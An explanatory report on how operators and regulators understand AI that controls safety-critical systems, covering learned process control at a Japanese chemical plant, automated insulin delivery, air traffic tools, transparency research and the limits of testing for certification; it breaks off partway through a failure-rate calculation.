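# What operators and regulators need to know about AI that controls safety-critical systems

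## AI in control loops and the people who must understand it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or wrong action can kill or seriously injure people. Air traffic control, the dosing of medicines and the running of chemical plants all depend on such systems, and all three used automation long before it was called artificial intelligence. The newer development is machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from data or from practice in a simulator instead of being given them by an engineer. Operators, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and control-room staff, must understand the resulting system well enough to work with it while it runs, and regulators, the public authorities that approve it, must know enough to judge beforehand whether it is safe to allow. Both groups ask for "transparency", but they sometimes mean different things by it.

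### The control loop

A control loop repeatedly measures, decides and acts. For example, suppose a water tank drains through an open pipe at the bottom and fills through a pipe with a valve. The plant's staff want the water at 2 metres. A sensor measures the level, and a software controller compares the reading with the target and computes how far to open the valve. A motor moves the valve, the level responds, and the loop repeats, perhaps once a second.

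Many industrial loops compute the opening with a formula called PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the error (the target minus the measured level), the valve opening u is

u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u₀ is the normal opening, and an engineer picks the three numbers Kp, Ki and Kd, known as gains. Suppose the normal opening is 40% and Kp is 50 percentage points per metre. When the level drops to 1.8 metres, the error is 0.2 metres and the proportional term opens the valve by another 10 points, to 50%. The integral term adds up the error over time, so the valve keeps opening if the shortfall persists, such as when someone is drawing more water than usual. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing and reduces overshoot.

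PID is simple, but it has limits. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, traces it to Nicolas Minorsky in 1922 and says that it works badly when several disturbances occur at once or the target changes often, so staff end up working the valves by hand. Engineers have therefore added methods that look ahead, such as model predictive control. The software uses a mathematical model to forecast the process, picks the action that should keep it closest to the target, and repeats the calculation at each step. This is still a written control law, in the sense that people chose the equations and can read them.

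A learned controller keeps the sensor and the valve but replaces the formula. In reinforcement learning, engineers build a simulator of the tank and define a reward, a score that falls with every centimetre off target and, say, every unit of energy wasted. The program tries valve openings in the simulator and adjusts its internal numbers to raise the score. The result is a policy, a function that turns measurements into valve openings. The policy depends heavily on the reward. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped develop the plant algorithm described below, calls the design of the reward the key to the method.

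The policy is still a calculation, and if it has stopped learning and contains no random element, the same measurements will always give the same opening. But nobody chose its numbers individually, and none of them need have a meaning of its own, as Kp does. An engineer can read the immediate response to any shortfall from Kp. With a learned policy, the engineer can run the software to see the response to one shortfall at a time, but a thousand good responses do not guarantee that the next will be good. There are also new sources of error, such as a simulator that models the outflow incorrectly or a reward that omits something the staff care about.

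### Advice, supervised action and action alone

How much the AI matters to the person in the control room depends on how much control it has. It may only advise, for example by proposing a valve opening that a person must then carry out. It may act under supervision, moving the valve itself while someone watches and can stop it. Or it may act alone, with nobody watching closely enough to step in before the action takes effect. European aviation guidance has its own scale of AI levels, from assistance to advanced automation.

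Yokogawa's 2022 release also distinguishes AI systems by what they output. In the tank, the AI could set the valve opening directly, set a target level for an ordinary PID loop to reach, or suggest a target for a person to consider. If the AI sets the target for a PID loop, a bad output gives the loop a bad target, but the loop still follows it in a way that engineers already understand. That intermediate layer is missing when the AI moves the valve directly.

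*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes automation as shifting people from direct operation to supervision. It argues that in high-risk operations AI should serve only as a support tool, with a human making the final decision. This rule is stricter than current practice. A device that adjusts an insulin dose every few minutes through the night is high-risk, and it would be useless if someone had to confirm each adjustment.

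### Three real systems and where they stand in 2026

In air traffic control, the clearest examples are advisory tools. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines two in its concept paper on machine learning. One predicts an aircraft's path in space and time, using AI to estimate the rates of climb and descent. The other helps controllers separate arriving aircraft by time instead of distance. In a strong headwind, aircraft cover the ground more slowly, so a gap fixed in miles takes longer to fly and fewer aircraft land per hour. Setting the gap in seconds avoids this. The tool converts the required time into a distance and marks it on the radar display, and the air traffic controller still instructs the pilots.

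Time-based separation does not need machine learning. London Heathrow introduced it in 2015 with conventional calculations, though a learned model can refine the estimate of how fast each aircraft will fly the last few miles. EASA presents its use cases as demonstrators for guidance that is not yet final. They show where the industry wants to use learned models, but they are weaker evidence than a learned tool in daily service would be.

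Automated insulin delivery is much further along. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to dose it themselves. Too much can lower blood glucose enough to cause unconsciousness or death. The loop has the same structure as the tank's. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm computes a dose and a pump delivers it. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems on sale commonly adjust delivery every five minutes and forecast glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead. Wearers still have to enter the carbohydrates in their meals, except with the iLet, which needs only a rough description of the meal.

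Delay is one reason the wearer still has a role. The sensor reading lags behind blood glucose, and rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). A loop that waits for glucose to rise after a meal therefore delivers insulin late. Between meals and overnight, though, the pump doses with nobody watching, and it comes closest of the three systems to acting alone.

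Most of these devices do not use a learned model. Galeano and colleagues list four systems with model predictive control (CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ), one with PID (the MiniMed 780G) and one with fuzzy logic, a method built on graded if-then rules. A device labelled "adaptive" or "self-learning" may only fit doses to its wearer, rather than learn an entire control policy from data. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the iLet's algorithm as adaptive because it starts from the user's body weight alone and needs no other dosing settings. Neural networks have reached the trial stage. In a pilot study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues review, a neural-network controller kept glucose in the target range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established predictive algorithm, and used a sixth of the computation.

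Conventional systems are still spreading. In March, MiniMed (2026) announced US clearance of a smaller pump that adjusts and corrects insulin doses automatically. In May, HospiMedica's *First Automated Insulin Delivery System Cleared for Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* (2026) reported that Control-IQ+ was the first such system cleared for pregnant users in the United States.

The best-documented case of a learned model directly controlling a hazardous process is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column at the plant separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The staff need to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and a sudden shower can upset the balance. Neither PID nor the plant's more advanced control software could manage this, so operators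 set two valves by hand. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, Yokogawa and the plant's owner, the chemical company JSR, let a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming) control those valves. People monitored it and, according to Yokogawa, basically did not need to intervene.

The two companies introduced the AI in stages. The algorithm first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then checked the model against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated case study, reports that at this stage operators typed the AI's proposed valve settings into the control system themselves. The same algorithm therefore went from advising operators to acting under supervision through a change in its connection to the valves.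 The plant kept its emergency shutdown equipment and its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, so protection against an accident did not depend on the learned model alone.

The case study also reports that during the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A strange valve movement may be a clever adjustment or the start of a fault, and operators cannot tell which from the liquid level until later. The staff say that the operators have since grown comfortable with the AI and that some watch it to learn new techniques.

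ENEOS Materials, which took over JSR's synthetic rubber business in April 2022, formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa's release that month reported a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. These results are good evidence that the system ran but weaker evidence of how well it performed, because Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials supplied them together and both benefit from them. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a new version of its CENTUM plant control system with AI functions as standard, announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The control function runs models produced by FKDPP, and operators follow it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary. The latest source on the Yokkaichi column is the undated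 case study, which describes the AI as still in routine use.

### The people and organisations involved

Five roles recur in all three fields.

- The operator is the person who supervises or works with the system while it runs, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a clinician or a control-room operator. Someone who wears an insulin pump is in the same position, usually without the training.
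- The operating organisation is the airline, hospital or plant owner that runs the system. At Yokkaichi it is ENEOS Materials.
- The maker develops the system and applies for its approval.
- The regulator is the public authority that approves the system and oversees it in use, together with any body that certifies on its behalf.
- The investigator is the official who reconstructs an accident or incident afterwards.

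Legal texts use "operator" differently. In European aviation law, an aircraft operator is the person or company that operates the aircraft, so the operator of a scheduled flight is the airline. The EU AI Act uses the word for any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. An airline pilot at work is therefore an operator in the everyday sense, but not under either law.

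### Transparency, explanation, interpretability and traceability

Transparency means giving people information they can use about what a system does, how it does it and within what limits. For the tank, that might be a screen showing the level, the target and the valve opening, with a note that engineers tested the AI only for levels between 1 and 3 metres. It might also be a file on the simulator and the reward. A file of ten thousand model parameters would not provide transparency for a night-shift operator, who could not use it.

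An explanation is narrower than transparency. It is information about how or why the system produced a given output, for example that the valve opened to 60% because the outflow rose and the level had been falling for two minutes. Chen draws much the same distinction in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a report on a 2024 discussion in Singapore, where transparency covers the whole system and explainability covers the reasons behind its outcomes.

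Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out from a model's own structure how inputs lead to outputs. The PID formula is highly interpretable. A large learned policy usually is not, although someone can still offer an explanation of a single valve movement, which may or may not be true. An interpretable model is not necessarily transparent, because its maker can keep even a simple formula secret.

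Traceability means that someone can use records to follow an output back to the sensor readings at the time, the version of the model then running, the simulator it was trained on and the person who approved the change. It does not require anyone to understand the model's reasoning. The Yokkaichi case shows why traceability is needed. Yokogawa said in a 2023 release that the same AI control model could remain in use after the 2022 maintenance shutdown, but its case study says that a new, more stable version began work in April 2022. An operator might never notice the difference, but an investigator would first have to establish which version was running, and a regulator would want to know whether it was the approved one.

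Chen's report recommends giving users a general understanding of the system, its risks and its limitations, and giving regulators evidence that the data and the model's performance comply with the rules. That is a sensible start, but its worked example is a bank customer whose loan application an AI has turned down, and that customer has days to read a letter. Once the valve starts to move, the operator at the tank has perhaps two minutes to decide whether to leave it alone. The regulator has months, but must consider every possible valve movement. Some people argue that information that serves one of them well will serve the other badly.

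## What operators need to know, and when

An operator supervising an AI controller mostly watches it work, and needs information mainly for the times when the controller may be going wrong. Research on this need began with conventional automation, decades before a learned controller ran a chemical plant. It has produced several theories of what a display should show and a few studies that asked operators what they wanted to see.

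### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation can make the hard parts of the job harder by removing the easy parts.

Taking over from a computer is hard because skill fades without practice. An operator who once moved a valve smoothly to a new position may, after a year of watching a computer do it, overshoot and make the level oscillate. Takeovers also tend to come when something is wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that in manually run plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel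 for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a computer immediately doesn't have time to do this and must act on very little information.

People can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens, so alarms have to do much of the monitoring. The plant installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account. Nobody can therefore check each decision as the computer makes it. Bainbridge called the task of monitoring it impossible, because the operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it was not good enough to run the process.

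Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the water tank from the previous section springs a leak. The software controller opens the valve a little further every few minutes, and the level stays at 2 metres. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer stop the level from falling. A display that compared the valve opening with its usual value would have revealed the leak much earlier.

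Bainbridge concluded that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even when another method would work better. A learned policy chosen for its performance rarely meets that condition. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI were in the position that Bainbridge had described 40 years earlier.

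### Situation awareness and agent transparency

At such a moment, the operator lacks situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the definition that Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, published in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. At the tank, perception means seeing that the level is 1.8 metres and falling while the valve is 60% open. Comprehension means realising that more water is leaving than the valve lets in. Projection means working out that, at 10 centimetres a minute, the level will reach 1 metre in eight minutes, and that engineers never tested the AI below that point.

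When the AI moves the valve, the operator also has to keep track of the AI. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's levels for this purpose at the US Army Research Laboratory. An "agent" here is a robot or a piece of software that pursues a goal with some independence. The model sorts the information that its display should give the operator into three levels:

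- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For the tank: the target is 2 metres and the valve is about to open from 60% to 70%.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the action and the constraints that went into it. The outflow has risen, and opening the valve faster would disturb other equipment on the same pipe.
- Level 3 is the predicted result, with the chance of success and the uncertainty. The level should be back at 2 metres in six minutes, give or take two.

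Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, and each builds on the one before, whereas the agent transparency levels describe what is on the screen and need not build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. A later paper from the same programme, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues' *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the three levels as independent. On this account, an operator in a hurry can most easily do without the reasons for an action, although reasons are what people usually mean by an explanation.

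The 2018 paper also argues for showing the reasons when there is time. An agent may base its plan on three constraints, one of which the operator knows is irrelevant. Suppose the software sends a drone the long way round to avoid a closed area, but the area reopened ten minutes ago. The route and arrival time look reasonable, so the operator can spot the mistake only by seeing the list of constraints. The operator can then tell the software to drop the outdated one.

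Transparency is meant to produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is. A good display should make operators less likely to override a correct action or accept a bad one. Chen and colleagues therefore did not expect transparency always to raise trust, since a display that shows an agent is unreliable should lower it. They also acknowledged that every item on the screen gives the operator more to read, so they suggested combining items into simple graphics and having the computer work out the projections.

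### Showing the limits of the problem

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in the early 1990s, bases the display on the task instead of the agent. The display shows the limits that physics and rules place on any solution, whether a person or a machine proposes it.

A drone's battery is a good example. The display could show a battery symbol at 40%, but the operator would still have to work out what that meant for the route. Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, describe an alternative that draws the remaining energy on the map as the area in which the drone can still manoeuvre. In still air, the geometry is simple. Let d be the straight-line distance from the drone to its destination and R the distance that the battery still allows. The drone can pass through a point P only if

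(distance from drone to P) + (distance from P to destination) ≤ R

The points that satisfy this condition fill an ellipse with the drone and the destination as its foci. Halfway along, the ellipse extends ½√(R² − d²) to each side of the direct line. If the destination is 8 km away and the battery allows 10 km, the drone can swing up to 3 km to either side. If the battery allows only 8.5 km, that falls to about 1.4 km. A battery symbol would show a 15% loss, but the ellipse shows that the drone has lost more than half its room for a detour. A headwind shrinks the ellipse further.

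With this display, an operator can see at a glance whether a proposed path is possible and how close it comes to a limit, without knowing how the software found it. That partly solves Bainbridge's problem, because the operator can judge whether a decision is acceptable by checking whether a line stays inside an ellipse. However, the ellipse does not show why the software chose one possible path over another. It also depends on estimates of battery and wind, and if the route planner uses the same estimates, an error in them will make a bad path look safe.

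### A drone and a landing aircraft

Designers have combined these ideas in different ways. Zou and Borst reviewed three European research projects that built displays for much the same task, resolving conflicts between aircraft. One project used a step-by-step preview of the solution, another a diagram of the possible solutions, and the third tables of numbers. They developed their taxonomy to try to fit such designs into one scheme.

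Transparency has three main parts. Operational transparency tells the operator about the system's state and goals, and about its actions and their effects. Engineering transparency concerns the system's internal mechanisms, such as how it searches for a solution and compares the options. Domain transparency, which comes from ecological interface design, shows the limits of the task and falls between the other two. These limits explain both why a solution is feasible and why the software searched only where it did.

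Zou and Borst applied the scheme to a future traffic management system for drones near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. There would be too many drones for people to direct by hand, so software would plan the routes and a person would supervise. In one of their scenarios, a medical drone carries emergency supplies from a hospital in Rotterdam to one in Delft. Its path crosses an area near the runway as an aircraft with people on board is about to land, and the software finds the drone a new route. The table lists the seven categories and the number of information items that Zou and Borst designed for each. The figures in the last column are invented for illustration.

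| Category | Part of the taxonomy | Items | What the operator learns about the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | Operational | 2 | The old and new paths, with a left turn at the second waypoint |
| Purpose or intent | Operational | 1 | The software is looking for the fastest route without a conflict |
| Expected outcomes | Operational | 8 | On the old path the drone would pass 300 m from the aircraft in 90 seconds; on the new one it stays 2 km away |
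| Domain constraints | Domain | 4 | The required separation, the room the battery allows, the permitted flight area and the wind |
| Explored solutions | Engineering | 3 | The grid of possible waypoints and the routes the software tried |
| Cost values | Engineering | 1 | 310 seconds for the chosen route, 345 for a detour round the other side |
| Computational process | Engineering | 1 | An animation of the search spreading across the grid |

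Expected outcomes and cost values both put numbers on a route, but the cost in this system is only flight time and doesn't account for uncertainty about the weather. The lowest-cost route could therefore still carry a noticeable chance that the drone would lose safe separation if the wind changed. An operator would find the predicted probability of losing separation under expected outcomes.

The engineering categories matter more when the software fails. If it reports that it can find no route, Zou and Borst suggest working down through the categories. The expected outcomes of the old path show that the drone has to move because an aircraft has just arrived. The constraints may show that the battery is low or the headwind is strong. If neither explains the failure, the fault may lie in the search. For instance, the software's grid points might be too far apart to detect an 80-metre gap that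 the drone could fly through, and the operational categories would not reveal this.

### What 24 air traffic controllers and drone experts said

Zou and Borst surveyed 12 licensed air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts, mostly engineers and pilots, from Europe and China. Participants rated how useful each of the 20 items would be for understanding and supervising the routing software, on a five-point scale from "not at all useful" to "extremely useful". They rated the items for three scenarios: the single medical drone, the same drone when the software could not find a route, and a busy scene with several drones on different missions. They then sorted the items into groups they devised themselves. Afterwards they rated pictures of the proposed displays, but only for the first and third scenarios.

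On the whole, participants found all 20 items of some value. Both professions strongly preferred operational information to engineering information. The preference measured 0.90 among the air traffic controllers and 0.91 among the drone experts, on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone with a preference leaned the same way. The real gap may be wider, because Zou and Borst counted the four domain items in both averages. One air traffic controller wanted to know why the software gave a route and what its disadvantages were, but saw no use in knowing how it found the route. A drone expert thought the inner workings were something to look at afterwards.

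Participants' preferences changed with the scenario. In the busy scene, they rated engineering information even lower, and some said that too much information would overwhelm them. They rated engineering information highest when the software failed, and some wanted anything that would help them understand the failure. Zou and Borst's explanation is that operators accept a system when it does what they expect, and start asking how it works inside when it does not.

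The statistics support only part of that account. *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems* (Zou and Borst, 2023), the first report on the survey, shows that engineering information scored significantly higher among air traffic controllers in the failure scenario than in the busy one (p = 0.009). Its rise from the simple scenario to the failure scenario was not significant. For the drone experts, the written descriptions produced no significant differences between scenarios. It is therefore fairly clear that the air traffic controllers had less use for engineering information in heavy traffic, but much less clear that a failure makes operators want more of it than they do on an ordinary day.

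The pictures changed opinions only a little. Air traffic controllers found the information less useful than they had expected in the simple scene and more useful in the busy one, while drone experts rated it lower in both. Zou and Borst attributed the lower ratings to concerns about clutter. The two professions did not differ significantly overall, but they disagreed about some items. Drone experts liked the predicted probability of losing separation, while controllers cared more about where the aircraft would come too close. One controller remarked that air traffic control does not work with probabilities. More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see the algorithm's inner workings.

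When participants sorted the items themselves, both professions arrived at three groups: expected outcomes, the solution and its limits, and the internal process. Zou and Borst take this as support for their taxonomy. The match is close but not exact, because participants grouped the system's goals with its internal process, whereas the taxonomy classes them as operational.

Participants also ranked ways of intervening, and more than half of those in each profession put direct control of the drone first. This matters for display design because information about a bad route is of little use to someone who cannot change the route.

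These results show only what participants said they needed. Nobody in the survey supervised a drone, even in a simulator, so participants judged the displays from their experience of other work and how they imagined the new job. People can ask for information that slows them down, or reject information that would have helped them. Over half of the participants expected the extra workload to be manageable, but Zou and Borst warn against relying on this because there was no live traffic to manage. Only simulator trials and similar experiments can measure whether a display improves decisions.

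The results may not fully apply to learned systems, because the routing software in the survey does not use machine learning. It searches a grid, and a designer can draw every step of the search. A neural network that has learned to steer a drone may not perform a search that a designer could draw. Zou and Borst propose extending the engineering categories to training data, training methods and trained models, but they have not tested that version with operators.

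### What other operators ask for

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, questioned an assumption behind much of this work, that operators want explanations. They interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI had found a conflict between two aircraft and proposed turning one and changing the other's altitude. They said whether they would need an explanation for each of 11 goals, such as ensuring safety or learning from the AI.

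All eight needed an explanation for writing a report afterwards, and seven needed one for justifying the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted to know why the AI had treated two similar conflicts differently. When the AI's advice matched their own assessment, seven didn't need an explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on request. When the advice differed from their assessment, four wanted an explanation, and the rest were undecided or content without one. One said an explanation could completely change their decision, while another said they wouldn't need to hear the reasons after rejecting the advice.

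The participants ranked the goals by importance, putting safety first and writing reports and talking to supervisors last. They therefore wanted explanations most consistently for the tasks that mattered least to them in live traffic. With eight people, the differences in rank were not statistically significant, but the pattern fits what they said about time. Two of them wanted explanations for learning from the AI mainly after live work. One of the two said there is no room for creativity during operations, because a surprising solution makes an air traffic controller unpredictable to colleagues.

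When the goal was to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system, five of the eight thought an explanation unnecessary, and one said that someone who distrusts the AI will distrust its explanations too. These answers were less expected, because researchers often present explanations as a way to win over sceptical users. Fennedy and colleagues still see explanations as a way to build trust, alongside evidence of reliable performance, but these five would probably need that evidence first.

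Seafarers have different worries. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed people from the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Respondents saw still images of ships on converging courses, then an AI assistant's recommended manoeuvre, with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. About half of the 66 people who finished the survey were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of navigation on the bridge. Another 100 people opened the survey but did not complete it.

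Most participants found the assistant's output easy to understand, and few said it had changed what they intended to do. The second result is hard to interpret because the assistant was always right and the participants usually were too, so they seldom had reason to change their plans. Trust was about the same in simple and crowded encounters, and the typical response to positive statements about trust was neutral.

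The written comments are more informative. Some participants thought the assistant would help young officers gain confidence or save time to look at the situation more closely. Others feared that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that juniors would never learn to judge traffic. Bainbridge raised the same concern about fading skills in a different setting. They also worried about distraction and extra alarms, and about what the assistant would do if a sensor failed or someone jammed or faked the satellite positioning signal.

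None of the 20 items on Zou and Borst's list would show the operator whether the position data are sound. If the positions were false, the new route, the predicted separation and the search animation could all look normal while the real drone flew towards the aircraft. The operator would need a separate warning when two position sources disagreed or one stopped updating.

Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) screened 236 articles and analysed 48 for a wider review, *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*. In line with these surveys, they found that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results and behaviour. They also found that telling users about a system's limitations and possible failures can increase their trust.

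### How much an operator has time to read

Collision avoidance in an airliner shows how tight the limits can be. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) describes a resolution advisory as a recommended vertical manoeuvre, or a restriction on one, that keeps the aircraft apart from another that threatens it. Assume that the pilots should begin to respond within five seconds and that they read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading. An explanation of 60 words would then take

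60 ÷ 240 = 0.25 minutes = 15 seconds

A message that takes 15 seconds to take in needs three times as long as the pilots have. Five seconds is enough for 20 words if they do nothing else, but they also have to fly the aircraft. A spoken command such as "climb, climb" takes about a second.

The same equipment also gives pilots context by issuing traffic advisories, which show the direction, distance and relative altitude of a nearby aircraft so that the crew can look for it. These advisories normally come before a command to climb or descend, so the crew can understand the situation before they have to act quickly on a short instruction.

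Air traffic controllers in the study by Fennedy and colleagues asked for something similar. One wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. Two minutes is enough to read 480 words at the same reading speed, but hardly any controller in charge of a busy sector could spend all that time reading. During live work, participants preferred a "Why?" button or a few keywords that they could switch off. One suggested a ten-word message, which would take two and a half seconds to read, saying that aircraft A on one heading was now clear of aircraft B on another. For reviews after the shift, they wanted much more, including pictures of the traffic and explanations attached to a radar replay.

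An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 96 adjustments in an eight-hour night, while its wearer sleeps. The wearer needs an alarm loud enough to wake them if their glucose falls too low, and perhaps a summary in the morning if the night went badly, but not an explanation of every adjustment.

In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley distinguishes transparency from explanation by timing. Situation awareness depends on transparent displays that show what the system is doing now and what it will do next. Explainable AI mostly explains past behaviour, which helps people build a mental model, a general understanding of how the system behaves. If an operator reads an explanation of a valve movement after the shift, it comes too late for that day's decisions, but it may help them recognise the same movement when they see it again.

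## What regulators need to know, and why testing alone cannot supply it

An explanation of why the valve is opening now may help an operator, but it is of little use to a regulator, because even a perfect explanation of one output covers only one situation. The regulator has to know whether the AI will keep the water at a safe level for as long as the plant uses it, including during droughts, when pipes burst, when sensors are worn, and after hurried repairs.

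In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described the problem as how to introduce AI with evidence proportionate to its effect on safety and operations. The amount of evidence needed also depends on how far people rely on the output. A tool may not need formal qualification if engineers fully and independently verify everything it produces, but it does if a safety-related task uses its output unchecked. An AI that moves a valve once a second is among the systems that need the most evidence, because nobody can check each action before it takes effect.

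### How conventional software earns approval

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railways and other organisations, describes the usual development process for an airliner. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed. The more severe the consequences, which range from no effect on safety to catastrophe, the more rigorous the development has to be. The engineers then write requirements and break them down into more detailed ones until a programmer can turn each into code. Reviews and tests check each level against the one above.

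For the water tank, the top requirement might be that the level never exceeds 3 metres. A more detailed requirement would be that the software closes the valve fully when the reading passes 2.8 metres, which a single line of code can do. A reviewer can trace that line back to its requirement, or trace the requirement forward to the line and its test. If a line has no requirement behind it, the software may do something nobody asked for. Testers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If no test has reached a line, either a test or a requirement is probably missing.

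Industrial plant follows a similar pattern under a general standard, IEC 61508. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024; XAI means explainable AI) summarises the process. The maker identifies dangerous situations and assesses the risk of each. The maker then uses prescribed methods to avoid design errors and shows that the probability of random hardware faults stays below a set maximum. An independent body checks that the work meets the standard.

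This kind of planned work, called assurance, gives the regulator grounds to believe that disciplined people looked hard for faults and understood what each part of the software was for, but it does not prove that the software is free of faults.

### Where a trained model breaks the chain

Suppose a small neural network replaces the formula for the tank. It takes in the level and the outflow, passes them through two layers of 64 units and puts out a valve opening. Such a network has 4,417 learned numbers, and the code that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions. A reviewer can trace that code to a requirement to run the network correctly, but no requirement explains why one of the learned numbers is 0.317 and not 0.316.

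Code coverage also stops being informative. Delseny and colleagues point out that most inputs run the same code, so a single test at 2 metres can cover all of it without showing how the network behaves at 2.8 metres. Testing the learned numbers one at a time doesn't help either, because the network's behaviour depends on their combined effect.

One of the 15 experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed said that testers of ordinary software rely on two assumptions, often unwritten. The first is that one test can stand for a whole class of similar inputs. If the code closes the valve above 2.8 metres, a test at 2.9 is good evidence about 2.95. The second is that a competent programmer's mistakes are at least partly predictable. A trained network undermines both assumptions, because nobody knows in advance which inputs it treats alike and no programmer wrote its decision rule.

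Sometimes the engineers cannot even write the requirement. In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues give the example of software that must detect pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing the word to "person" includes them, but then someone has to define what counts as a person in a camera image. People use machine learning for such tasks because nobody can write the rule. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the training data must count as part of the specification. If the data contain no wheelchair users at night, the specification is incomplete, and a reviewer could look through thousands of photographs without noticing the omission.

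The white paper covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Yokkaichi's controller learned by trial and error in a simulator, so a reviewer would have to examine the simulator and the reward in much the same way as labelled training data.

Delseny and colleagues also looked for precedents in technology that regulators already accept. Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, are statistical and depend heavily on data. An aviation standard covers that one use in detail, including the type and number of tests. But a Kalman filter contains a model of the physics and has few inputs. Modern processors are too complex for anyone to review completely, and regulators accept them partly because they have been widely used for a long time and the rate of newly discovered errors has fallen. A model trained for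 one plant has no such record when it is first used.

### The evidence that has to take its place

If the learned numbers cannot be traced to requirements, the regulator needs evidence about how the maker produced them and how the model behaves. Some of this evidence concerns who collected and labelled the data, what errors the data contain, and whether they represent the conditions in service. Representativeness is difficult to show because, as Delseny and colleagues note, nobody can demonstrate that a sample matches the true mix of conditions without knowing that mix. Their group disagreed about whether the training data must be representative too, or only the test data. Dropping the requirement for training data would make development easier, but the maker might then discover very late that the model had learned from poor data.

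Regulators also need to know how well the model generalises, meaning how well it performs on cases it did not see in training. Good test scores can be misleading. In a well-known example that the white paper mentions, software that distinguished wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow in the background. If the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, the software passes the test because they have snow in the background too.

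The regulator also needs to know whether the system is robust. A change in the reading from 2.00 to 2.01 metres should not swing the valve from nearly closed to fully open, and a dead sensor that reports zero should not flood the tank. For some small networks, a mathematical proof can settle part of this question.

All these results hold only within the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the maker designed and tested the AI. For the tank's AI, that range is 1 to 3 metres. The regulator needs to know where the range ends, how the system detects that it has left the range, and what happens then. A model that performs well inside its range and hands over control safely at the edge may be acceptable even if nobody knows how it would behave outside.

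### Three billion hours without a failure

The maker cannot replace all this work by running the finished system until it is shown to be safe, because that would take too long. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) identifies the most frequently quoted target as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which comes from civil aviation. This target is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. At one failure per billion hours, the chance of at least one catastrophe from this system is about 9%, and an airliner has many such systems.

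Assume that failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

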